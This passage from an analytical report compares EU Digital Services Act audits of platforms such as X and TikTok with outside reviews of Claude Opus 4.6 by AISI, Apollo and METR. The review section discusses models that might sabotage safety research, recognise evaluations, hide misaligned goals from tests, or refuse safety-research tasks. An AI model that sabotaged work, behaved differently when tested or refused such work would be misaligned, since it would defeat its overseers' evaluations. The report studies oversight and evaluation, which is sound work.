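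The fall from 11% to 6% probably reflects some real improvement. For example, negative conclusions on the duty to give users reasons for a restriction (Article 17(1)) fell from 26% to 5%. But the percentages leave out conclusions that auditors withheld. If one auditor gives a negative conclusion and the next withholds a conclusion on the same obligation, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform changed nothing. Four platforms also had their first audit in the second round, so the two rounds don't cover the same set of platforms.

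Some results got worse. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people promptly what it decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%, the highest of any obligation. The share on giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in reporting illegal content, rose from zero to 23%.

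Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share in the second, at 23%. However, its auditor gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each one once for every obligation in the article, so a single negative could count several times. KPMG names Snapchat and Stripchat, a pornography site, as the only platforms without a negative conclusion on any obligation in the second round, but notes elsewhere in the same analysis that the audit report on X contains none either.

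### The third round

No complete count of the third round was available by early December 2026 because some platforms had not yet published their reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the consulting firm FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and create privacy risks for adults, but FTI rejected this reasoning.

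Generative AI now appears throughout the risk assessments that platforms publish with their audits. Google added the risks of people using AI when they are thinking about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly discussed images made elsewhere. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, is investigating X over such images made by X's own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who checked only that X had a section on synthetic images could miss how little X said about images made with its own tools.

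### What auditors tested in recommender systems

Two articles deal specifically with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters in plain language and to let users switch between any options. Article 38 requires at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Between 13% and 25% of the conclusions on these provisions were negative in the first round, according to KPMG, and none were in the second.

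In its second-round audit of X, BDO based a positive conclusion on staff interviews and checks of the platform. The auditors followed a link from the terms of service to a page about the recommender system and judged that the language was plain. They checked that the page listed the most significant criteria and explained their relative importance. They then opened the home timeline and confirmed that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs.

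Two conclusions with the same label can rest on very different evidence. BDO's steps can establish that X published an explanation and that the tabs exist, but none of them, as BDO describes them, involves comparing the explanation with the code that ranks posts. EY did make such a comparison at YouTube, though as part of its work on risk assessment. It inspected the model documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched those YouTube had published.

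Some comments in the second round are hard to reconcile with a positive conclusion. KPMG found that many platforms still gave too little detail on how they weighted the parameters. Article 27(2) requires platforms to give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, so a platform that left them out did not fully comply. Under the regulation, a comment shouldn't concern compliance itself. An auditor might answer that the explanation was adequate but could be clearer. Otherwise, "positive with comments" is being used as a qualified conclusion.

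The duty to offer a feed without profiling raises a similar problem. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't keep a user's choice of such a feed. Holznagel points out that EY didn't mention this as a problem in its first audits, apparently because its criteria didn't require the choice to be effective. In May 2026 Ireland's media regulator began to examine whether manipulative design on the two platforms may stop people from choosing a feed without profiling (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). An investigation doesn't prove a breach, but an auditor could have tested with little effort whether the choice lasted, by selecting the feed without profiling on a few accounts and checking them the next day.

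A recommender system's effects on its users fall mainly under Article 34, on assessing "systemic" risks such as harm to public health or civic debate, and Article 35, on reducing them. For these articles, auditors mostly checked procedures. At YouTube, for example, EY inspected the scores and thresholds that Google had used to rate each risk, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had assessed the risks itself. EY also gave no assurance on the algorithms, an exclusion it later repeated for Google Play. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

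The regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are effective, including by comparing the situation before and after each measure. Auditors must always apply analytical procedures to algorithmic systems, and must also run tests if they have reasonable doubts. The regulation's introductory notes suggest reproducing accuracy figures, experimenting in simulated environments, collecting data from the live service and adversarial testing, in which the tester tries to make the system fail.

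In the second round, auditors' conclusions on the basic duty to assess risks were positive in 32% of cases, positive with comments in 45% and negative in 5%. Auditors withheld a conclusion in the other 18%. The high share of comments suggests that auditors found much to criticise but were reluctant to decide what the legal minimum was.

### What auditors tested in advertising

Article 26(1) requires platforms to label every advertisement, identify who is behind it and explain why the user is seeing it. At X, BDO looked at a sample of advertisements and found the label, the advertiser's name and the targeting information. BDO's description of this test doesn't give the sample size, though a separate appendix covers sampling.

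If an auditor checks 60 advertisements and finds a label on each, as many as 5% of all advertisements could still lack one, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to rare AI failures. The result is weaker if all 60 came from one test account, because platforms show different advertisements to different people. The European Commission's regulation requires auditors to take personalisation into account when they choose a sample, and to justify the sample's size and the sampling method in the report. It suggests sampling from the different groups of users that profiling creates, or calculating the margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable.

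Across all platforms, 37% of the second-round conclusions on Article 26(1) were positive with comments, up from 25%, and none were negative. Some comments concerned missing labels and incomplete targeting data. Since the law requires a label on each advertisement, a missing label is a failure to comply unless it falls below a materiality threshold. The regulation requires auditors to state such a threshold for each obligation. BDO wrote that it had applied no materiality for Article 26(1). Taken literally, this means that one missing label would have been enough for a negative conclusion.

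Auditors also disagree about what the law requires. Article 26(2) obliges platforms to give users a way to declare that a post is commercial. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms popular with influencers. All eight passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the obligation differently and some tested it more rigorously than others. At X, BDO accepted hashtags such as "#ad" as a way to declare commercial posts. In the second round, another platform received a negative conclusion, partly because users could not label commercial content in one of its features. Users can type a hashtag almost anywhere, so BDO's reading would make the obligation very easy to meet.

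Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of advertisements. In the first round, 22% of the conclusions on its first paragraph were negative and another 56% came with comments. Results improved in the second round, but platforms still had trouble making the data easily accessible.

A related weakness affects the transparency reports in which platforms publish figures on their own conduct. According to Zornetta (2026), calls for outside verification assume that these reports can guide public policy only if someone can reliably check the platforms' claims. The regulation accordingly requires auditors to assess whether the published information is free from material errors and omissions. The tests BDO described for Article 24(1), which covers disputes and suspended accounts, established that X's report included the required figures, but not that the figures were correct.

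### Two auditors at X

X is the clearest case of two auditors treating the same obligations differently. FTI did the first audit, published as X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), and BDO did the second.

| Obligation | FTI, first round | BDO, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Consider how recommender systems, advertising and similar factors affect risks (Article 34(2)) | Negative | Withheld |
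| Reduce the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | Withheld |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment for three years (Article 34(3)) | Withheld | Positive |

According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but never produced that assessment. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected it to consider that leaving the posts up might also create risk.

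The missing assessment could have been a scope limitation under ISAE 3000, because FTI couldn't know what was in it. But FTI had found other gaps in what X did produce, and these could support a negative conclusion on their own. FTI was more cautious about Article 34(3) and gave no conclusion, because it couldn't verify that X had kept the supporting documents or, in some cases, that they had ever existed.

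BDO gave a positive conclusion on Article 34(3), writing that it had ascertained that X preserved the risk assessment for at least three years. No assessment under the DSA could have been that old, because the Commission designated X as a very large platform in April 2023 and BDO's audit period ended in June 2025. BDO could have confirmed only that X still had the documents and planned to keep them.

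BDO's report on X refers to conclusions on 75 requirements, but BDO gave no conclusion on ten of them because the Commission was investigating those. For another 14, X had reported no relevant events during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a social network of X's size had nothing to report on that for ten months, and an auditor would have good reason to test the claim. BDO's conclusions on the remaining 51 requirements were positive or positive with comments.

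BDO's overall opinion on X was "'Negative' (Qualified)", and BDO wrote that it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps. "Negative" means non-compliance, while "qualified" means that a conclusion holds "except for" specified matters. But BDO explained the opinion by saying that it could not obtain enough evidence to form a conclusion on X's compliance, which is the language of a disclaimer.

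The regulation doesn't support BDO's negative overall opinion, because such an opinion requires at least one negative conclusion and BDO had none. Under ISAE 3000, missing evidence alone wouldn't justify an adverse conclusion either. Since the gaps in evidence included the main duties on systemic risk, the best choice would probably have been to disclaim a conclusion on overall compliance and report the other conclusions separately. The audits of Facebook and Instagram had the same problem in the second round, and their auditors gave no overall opinion.

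### Should auditors withhold conclusions during an investigation?

BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition. According to Albert, the group's position paper advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating. In the first round, EY withheld conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG on six for TikTok. FTI was the exception, giving X negative conclusions on systemic risk even though the Commission had opened proceedings on the same subject in December 2023.

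The auditors attribute the problem to missing evidence. EY wrote that the investigations might "present potentially significant contrary evidence" about Facebook's compliance. BDO wrote that it had too few documents on the Commission's reasons or benchmarks to identify all the risks or design suitable tests, and described this as a circumstance beyond X's control. Albert also sees an unstated reason, which is that an auditor who gives a clear conclusion may face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later reaches a different one.

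Holznagel argues that the practice has no legal basis. Nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets an auditor skip an obligation because a regulator is investigating it, and he considers three possible justifications:

- Sensitive information can justify redacting the public report, but not leaving out the audit work.
- A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a gap, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully.
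- The right not to incriminate oneself is weak for companies. At most, it would prevent authorities from using the information to impose a fine, and the auditors didn't invoke it anyway.

Holznagel also argues that an investigation should lead to more testing. Under the regulation, auditors must run tests when they have reasonable doubts, which can arise from outside indications of a problem. The regulation gives reports and guidance from the authorities as examples of such indications. Holznagel counts the opening of an investigation as one too, which is his interpretation, but a natural one.

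Under both the DSA and the regulation, an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. Disclaimers are therefore allowed in principle, which partly supports the auditors' position. The remaining dispute is whether an investigation really leaves the auditor with too little evidence.

A pending Commission investigation doesn't usually prevent an auditor from getting enough evidence. X still had its own records while the Commission investigated, unlike a company whose records the authorities have seized, and Article 37(2) entitles the auditor to all relevant data. BDO lacked the Commission's opinion of that evidence and anything the Commission had obtained from others, such as former employees. Evidence from others could matter in a particular case, but there is always some evidence an auditor hasn't seen, and ISAE 3000 requires only enough. BDO's uncertainty about the Commission's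 benchmarks is uncertainty about what the law requires, which an auditor has to deal with even when nobody is investigating.

Holznagel's objection is therefore a convincing argument against automatically withholding conclusions. An auditor could still test the obligation, report the facts, and disclaim a conclusion if a specific piece of evidence was missing. BDO wrote that it was unable to test the ten obligations, so readers don't learn what its tests would have found.

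When auditors withhold conclusions, readers get no independent view of the subjects that most concern the regulator. BDO withheld its conclusions on X's advertising archive in a report published in late November 2025. In early December the Commission fined X, in part because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. At TikTok, KPMG withheld its first-round conclusions on systemic risk. Almost two years later, in November 2026, the Commission said in preliminary findings on the "For You" feed that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the risk that its recommender system would lead users into long runs of videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). An auditor with access to TikTok's data might have raised the problem much earlier.

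Withholding conclusions also makes the audits harder to compare. A platform under investigation for ten obligations may have fewer negative conclusions than one the Commission has not investigated. Albert adds that if auditors continued to withhold conclusions until all appeals were over, the gaps could last for years.

### When the platform's own records are inadequate

Zalando, Facebook and Instagram had some of the highest shares of withheld conclusions in the second round. KPMG attributes Zalando's share to insufficient evidence, and Facebook's and Instagram's mainly to investigations.

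The gaps in Zalando's records are an ordinary scope limitation. A disclaimer on those grounds is more useful to readers than one based on an investigation, because a platform can improve its records before the next audit. For example, online marketplaces must notify customers who have bought an illegal product. In some second-round audits, the auditors couldn't reach a conclusion on this duty because the platform's records of those notices were incomplete. Those platforms can keep fuller records, whereas X had no way to give BDO the Commission's file.

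Zalando and X both received negative overall opinions, but Zalando's was given for a better reason. Deloitte found four cases of partial non-compliance at Zalando, any one of which would have been enough for a negative opinion. X's auditor found no failures but left ten obligations untested. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would miss this difference.

### ChatGPT's first audit

The audits will soon cover an AI assistant directly. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

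Under the European Commission's regulation, the first audit period starts four months after a company receives notice of its designation, and the auditor must complete the report within a year of that date. If OpenAI received the notice in August 2026, the period begins in December 2026 and the report is due by December 2027. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish the report, so the public may not see it until about March 2028.

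The auditor will have to decide whether OpenAI properly assessed and reduced the systemic risks of ChatGPT. The regulation's introductory notes, which already mention chat functions based on large language models, advise auditors to examine the company's controls first and choose tests based on how strong those controls are. If the controls are weak or the examination is inconclusive, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests of the system itself.

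The DSA doesn't set a figure like the 98% refusal rate in the invented developer's statement. It requires measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and if the auditor follows EY's approach at Facebook, OpenAI will turn those words into a benchmark. A benchmark of refusing 90% of requests about methods of self-harm might then lead to a "positive with comments" conclusion, when a benchmark of 98% would have led to a "negative" one. The auditor could avoid this by publishing its own interpretation of the law before testing, along with the languages, kinds of users and model versions it intends to sample.

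## What outside reviewers of frontier AI developers have written

No law prescribes the labels that outside reviewers of frontier AI developers must use, so reviewers choose their own. In early 2026, three of them examined Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains statements from AISI and from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, separately reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work. None of the three gave a formal assurance conclusion, but each result resembles one.

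| Reviewer | What the reviewer had | Result | Nearest result under ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A pre-release version, tested over three working days | No sabotage of safety research in its tests | Clean conclusion with limited assurance |
| Apollo | Two pre-release versions, received two days apart | No formal assessment | Disclaimer or withdrawal |
| METR | Anthropic's unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreement that the risk is very low, but uncertainty about one supporting claim | Qualified conclusion |

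### Finding nothing wrong

AISI tested whether the model would try to sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and found no instances in its set of tasks. This finding is close to the "nothing has come to our attention" conclusion of a limited assurance report.

AISI wrote that its tests might have missed sabotage that happens extremely rarely or only under conditions they did not include, and that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the tests. AISI tried a limited number of scenarios and looked only at the risk of sabotage of safety research. It tested an early version of the model, but later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed representative of the final version. The only visible edits to the published statement are brackets around the model's name.

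AISI could list these doubts as inherent limitations because it reported only what happened in its own tests. In this respect its statement is more like an agreed-upon procedures report, which has findings but no conclusion. If Anthropic had claimed that the model never sabotages research in use, some of the doubts would have counted as missing evidence instead. An assurance engagement would have required a claim about sabotage from Anthropic and criteria for what counts as sabotage. AISI would then have had to judge whether three days of testing produced enough evidence.

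Another of AISI's results would be much easier to turn into a claim that an auditor could check. Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% and 60% for two earlier models. A developer could publish such a figure with a definition of "refuse", and an auditor could rerun the tests.

### Declining to conclude

Apollo received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, meaning no extreme cases of the model acting against its developer's intentions, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. Anthropic had released the model and published the system card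 by 6 February, 11 days after Apollo received the second version.

Apollo and Anthropic wrote the published summary together, and in its last sentence they tell readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Without that sentence, many readers would have taken "no egregious misalignment" as a good result.

Apollo's decision was closer to a withdrawal than to a disclaimer, because Apollo stopped before doing the work an assessment would have needed. It also wasn't a disclaimer in the sense of ISAE 3000, since Apollo was not reporting on a particular claim against agreed criteria. Unlike many auditors' withdrawals, it became public, because Anthropic published the reason.

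Apollo might have been able to reach a conclusion despite the model's behaviour if it had had time to design better tests. A developer that sets the release date largely decides how much time an outside evaluator has before release, so an auditor would need to settle the amount of time before accepting the engagement.

### Agreeing with reservations

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is the closest of the three to an assurance report, because METR examined written claims. Anthropic's main claim was that the risk of Opus 4.6 substantially contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It supported this with four general claims:

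1. Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the tests.
4. Limits on the model's abilities make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

For each claim, METR rated the information and the analysis, and stated whether it agreed. A "significant issue" makes a claim meaningfully uncertain but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. A "critical issue" is severe enough for METR to disagree significantly with that conclusion. The two levels are similar to material and pervasive effects, except that METR judges a problem by its effect on Anthropic's main conclusion, while an auditor would also consider its effect on the decisions of the report's users.

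METR agreed with the main claim and found no critical issues, but it found significant issues in the analysis and rated its agreement with the third supporting claim as "uncertain". It expected that models could recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of less serious misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic had not caught in its assessment, and thought other problems might have gone unnoticed too.

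METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Three first answered that the model could likely be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two that this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which made the result 0 of 16. METR considered this a minor issue, but thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on them and that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. An auditor would have to ask whether leaving out the first answers was a material omission, although Anthropic had disclosed them in the system card.

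If METR had worked under ISAE 3000, its report might have included something like this invented passage:

> *Basis for qualified conclusion.* Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The model may have recognised the tests, and we could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether Anthropic's statement is correct. *Qualified conclusion.* In our opinion, except for the possible effect of the matter described under "Basis for qualified conclusion", Anthropic's statement is fairly stated, in all material respects.

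There is also an argument for a disclaimer. Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, and METR thought Anthropic's case on three of them was weaker because it relied on the same tests. METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That experience is good evidence against frequent and obvious failures, but much weaker evidence against rare failures or sabotage that nobody would notice.

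METR's review falls short of an assurance report mainly because there were no agreed criteria. The term "very low" is unquantified, and METR noted that Anthropic never specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim about dangerous goals. METR rated this as a minor issue, but an auditor would have reason to refuse the engagement until Anthropic defined its terms. METR also didn't state a level of assurance, so readers can't tell how much confidence it meant to express by "agree".

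### Redactions and control over publication

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR read all five and thought the removals were reasonable, but it suggested a more accurate label for the fifth and wrote that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. It added that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions.

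Unpublished evidence had mattered more a few months earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had claimed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR interviewed key employees, read internal documents and asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle on the report. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions, much like the written confirmations an auditor requests, but could not publish the answers. METR's agreement that the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information.

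A review can be valid even if it relies on information that readers can't see, as audits of company accounts routinely do. ISAE 3000 doesn't require comments on redactions like METR's, but they are useful because they give readers an independent view of whether the developer withheld too much.

The 2025 review most resembles a clean conclusion with recommendations. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions and "mostly agreed" with two of its three supporting claims. METR called the risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body, which would be two different conclusions under agreed criteria.

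Control over publication is a bigger concern. In 2026, Anthropic checked METR's review for sensitive information before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. METR reworded its description of one minor issue because of this check and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on the change. But Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR described this as part of a pilot and wants developers' future checks to cover only redactions.

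A client may also be able to keep an ISAE 3000 report private, so a veto over publication doesn't by itself rule out an assurance engagement. But if developers release only favourable reviews, the public will get too positive a picture, even if every published review is honest. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR tell people that a review was under way, since outsiders would then have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic also published Apollo's decision not to assess the model, which a company seeking only good publicity might have left out.

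METR went further than ISAE 3000 requires in showing what Anthropic had corrected. It started its official review on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and advised readers to rely on the review of the original. It used the same approach in May for a section of another Anthropic report, about the risks of AI automating research and development (METR, 2026).

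### Three responses to the same doubt

AISI, Apollo and METR all worried that Opus 4.6 might recognise their tests or Anthropic's. AISI reported its results and listed the problem as a limitation. Apollo gave no assessment. METR became uncertain about one claim but still agreed with the main one.

All three responses may be reasonable, because the reviewers had different jobs. AISI described what happened in a particular set of tests, whereas Apollo hoped to learn about the model's alignment in general. METR could also draw on internal documents and weeks of public use.

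Their observations differed too. Apollo saw the model mention testing often, but AISI found such remarks in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. The reviewers used different tasks and may have had different versions of the model, which could explain the difference. But without common criteria, a customer can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model and how much from the reviewers' standards.

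### How typical these reviews are

According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer shares more, the contract terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and whether the results are published. Readers may therefore not know whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

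Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, so they are partly describing their own field. By their account, the reviews of Opus 4.6 had unusually good access, because AISI and Apollo tested unreleased versions and METR saw internal documents.

Under one proposal, every audit report would cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. METR's 2026 review already covers nearly all of these, but not the level of assurance. Companies would get a chance to correct factual errors but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. It can be hard to tell correction from undue influence. For example, METR dropped or downgraded some criticisms after Anthropic privately sent it further information. This was sensible if the information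 was good, but outsiders can't check whether it was.

They also want auditors to be able to define their own criteria, whereas an auditor under ISAE 3000 may use the developer's criteria if those are suitable. Letting auditors define the criteria would make it harder for developers to choose an easy test. But a developer could fairly object if it learned of the criteria only after failing them, so the auditor should publish them before testing starts.

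A standard structure would make reports easier to compare, but reviewers would also need common wording for their conclusions. Under the same heading, one reviewer might write "we agree", another "we found no instances", and a third "the risk is low". The fixed wording in ISAE 3000 can seem stiff, but it lets readers who know what "except for" means recognise a qualified conclusion in any report.

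### What the White House accord requires

Outside review of frontier developers is about to become more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of the six companies that later agreed to hire external auditors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

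1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and oversees the response.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In December the companies added deadlines to it. According to Stan, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

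This order is awkward for an auditor because the standards that would supply the criteria may not exist yet when the auditor must decide whether to accept the engagement. The auditor could spend January planning and advising on what would make a standard testable, as long as they don't audit their own work. The companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January, so the committees will probably have no auditor's conclusion at that first meeting.

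It is also unclear what the auditors will examine. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the auditor's task as assessing whether a company's control and monitoring systems operate as intended. This is a familiar kind of engagement that can end in a conclusion on the controls over a stated period. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying in December that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean continuous testing of the models, with no conclusion at the end.

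As these outlets describe them, neither the accord nor the December commitments specify the form of the auditor's conclusion, the level of assurance or the professional standard. The external auditor may also be an "evaluator", so the work need not be an assurance engagement. METR's review of Opus 4.6 covered Anthropic's safeguards as well as the model, and a similar review would probably be enough. A company that hired an evaluator in December but then received no assessment, as happened with Apollo, would still have met the hiring deadline.

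Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and material findings. The differences between the three reviews of Opus 4.6 nonetheless support Desai's argument.

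The companies could choose an existing form of report. Desai mentions a new offering from the AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC. It combines SOC 2 examinations, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The SOC 2 examination would give the board committee a formal opinion, which the accountant can qualify. The main weakness of a report on controls is that a company can follow all its procedures and still release a model that behaves badly, and the technical tests would help with this.

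Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the published commitments requires companies to release the auditors' conclusions. Customers may learn only that a company has hired an auditor. A company that wants its audit to persuade outsiders should therefore use the engagement letter to name the standard, criteria and level of assurance, and agree to publish the conclusion whatever it is.

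## What happens after a modified conclusion

ISAE 3000 sets out how an auditor modifies a conclusion, but it doesn't require the developer to do anything afterwards. What follows depends on the developer, its customers and any regulator. Under Article 37(6) of the EU's DSA, however, a platform whose audit is not fully positive has a month to write an audit implementation report. For each of the auditor's recommendations, the platform must say how it will carry it out, or explain why it won't and describe any alternative.

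### How X answered its first auditor

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) has 37 entries, each responding to a finding by FTI. These six show the range of its answers.

| FTI's finding | FTI's conclusion | X's response |
|---|---|---|
| Users could not easily find the form for reporting illegal content | Positive with comments | Repaired the page in August 2024 |
| The transparency report gave one accuracy figure for content moderation in all languages | Negative | Promised separate figures for each language |
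| FTI could not verify that X had kept the documents behind its risk assessment | None | Put its risk assessments in a dedicated folder |
| Users could lie about their age | Negative | Declined |
| X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommender systems | Negative | Declined until the Commission decides |
| Users could search the advertising archive for only one country at a time | Positive with comments | Declined until the Commission decides |

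Albert's claim that X ignored FTI's recommendations is right about systemic risk, but X did act on other findings, including some that led to negative conclusions. In these examples, X accepted changes to web pages, published figures and record-keeping, but declined those that would have meant changing the product or rethinking its risks.

X's reasons for declining varied in quality. On age checks, it argued that minors were a very small share of its users, and that a technical standard FTI had suggested would involve collecting personal data that the DSA doesn't require platforms to collect. That is a real legal argument, whether or not it is correct. On systemic risk and the advertising archive, X used the same paragraph four times to say that the Commission was investigating, that the Commission's decision might conflict with FTI's findings, and that X would wait.

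Waiting for the Commission's decision makes sense when a change is expensive and the Commission might reject it. But the pending decision is a poor reason to refuse FTI's advice to define what each safety control is for and measure whether it works, because the Commission is very unlikely to forbid either.

X then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. X's next implementation report (X, 2025) has only ten entries for legal obligations, all rated "positive with comments" and none containing a recommendation. FTI's recommendations on systemic risk thus disappeared from the process, although X had not carried them out and no later auditor had found them mistaken.

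Albert argues that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold those conclusions. That is plausible, but the sequence of events can't prove a motive. The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require periodic changes.

Of the 19 platforms that published reports in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Since 16 of the 19 had received a negative overall opinion, at least 14 platforms kept an auditor that had given them one. On systemic risk, however, only X received negative conclusions, and a single case is not enough to estimate how much a negative conclusion on these duties raises the chance that a platform changes auditor.

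### Whether the Commission used the audits

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in a decision that drew on FTI's audit. *Commission Decision* (2025) covers three infringements, including one concerning the advertising archive. X argued in its defence that FTI's conclusion on the archive was positive. The Commission replied that audits inform its work but that it need not accept their outcome at face value.

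The Commission then used FTI's findings against X. The DSA requires platforms to make the archive available through an API, an interface that lets other software retrieve the data. FTI had tried the API and received an error message, which the Commission considered enough on its own to indicate a lack of compliance. The Commission also cited FTI's observation that the archive's search results were too difficult for an average user.

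These findings supported an existing case. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024, more than six weeks before FTI finished its report. The Commission relied mainly on its own testing of the archive, along with outside research. In one study, a researcher drew 250 advertisements at random from those shown to a group of French users and found only 58% of them in the archive's search results.

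FTI's findings were more useful than its conclusion. If the API didn't work, "positive with comments" was the wrong conclusion on that requirement and gave X an argument it should not have had, but the Commission could still use the facts in the report. BDO's report gave no conclusion on the archive, as the Commission noted in a footnote. Yet the API still malfunctioned when the Commission tried it again on 6 February 2025, in the middle of BDO's audit period. BDO could have run the same test without access to the Commission's files.

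X might also have reduced its difficulties by following FTI's 2024 recommendation to let users search several countries at once. X declined, and in 2025 the Commission objected that users could search for only one advertiser in one country at a time.

The other two DSA fines provide less evidence.

- **Temu, €200 million.** The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the shopping site's risk assessments, its answers to formal questions, customs data and a "mystery shopping" exercise in which testers bought products and checked their safety. It doesn't mention an audit, but the list is not exhaustive.
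- **AliExpress, €550 million.** The short announcement, the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), doesn't list the evidence. The fine was for failing to assess and reduce risks from illegal products. According to Albert, the first auditor of AliExpress had disclaimed a conclusion on the DSA's articles about those duties, so that audit could have supplied facts but no verdict.

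Outsiders can seldom check how much an audit contributed to a regulator's decision. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission had not published its decision on X, which became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

The decision also gives a future auditor more power than FTI had. X had to submit a plan for repairing the archive and improving researchers' access to data, including an independent audit of the repairs. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to make the changes, after which the audit must take place. X must fully implement any recommendations from the audit and can't respond to them by only citing regulatory uncertainty.

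An auditor who knows that every recommendation will be binding may make fewer of them, and a mistaken one is harder to resist. The choice and quality of the auditor therefore matter even more. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the audit arrangements in X's plan insufficient. The Commission still accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

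### Evidence from company accounts

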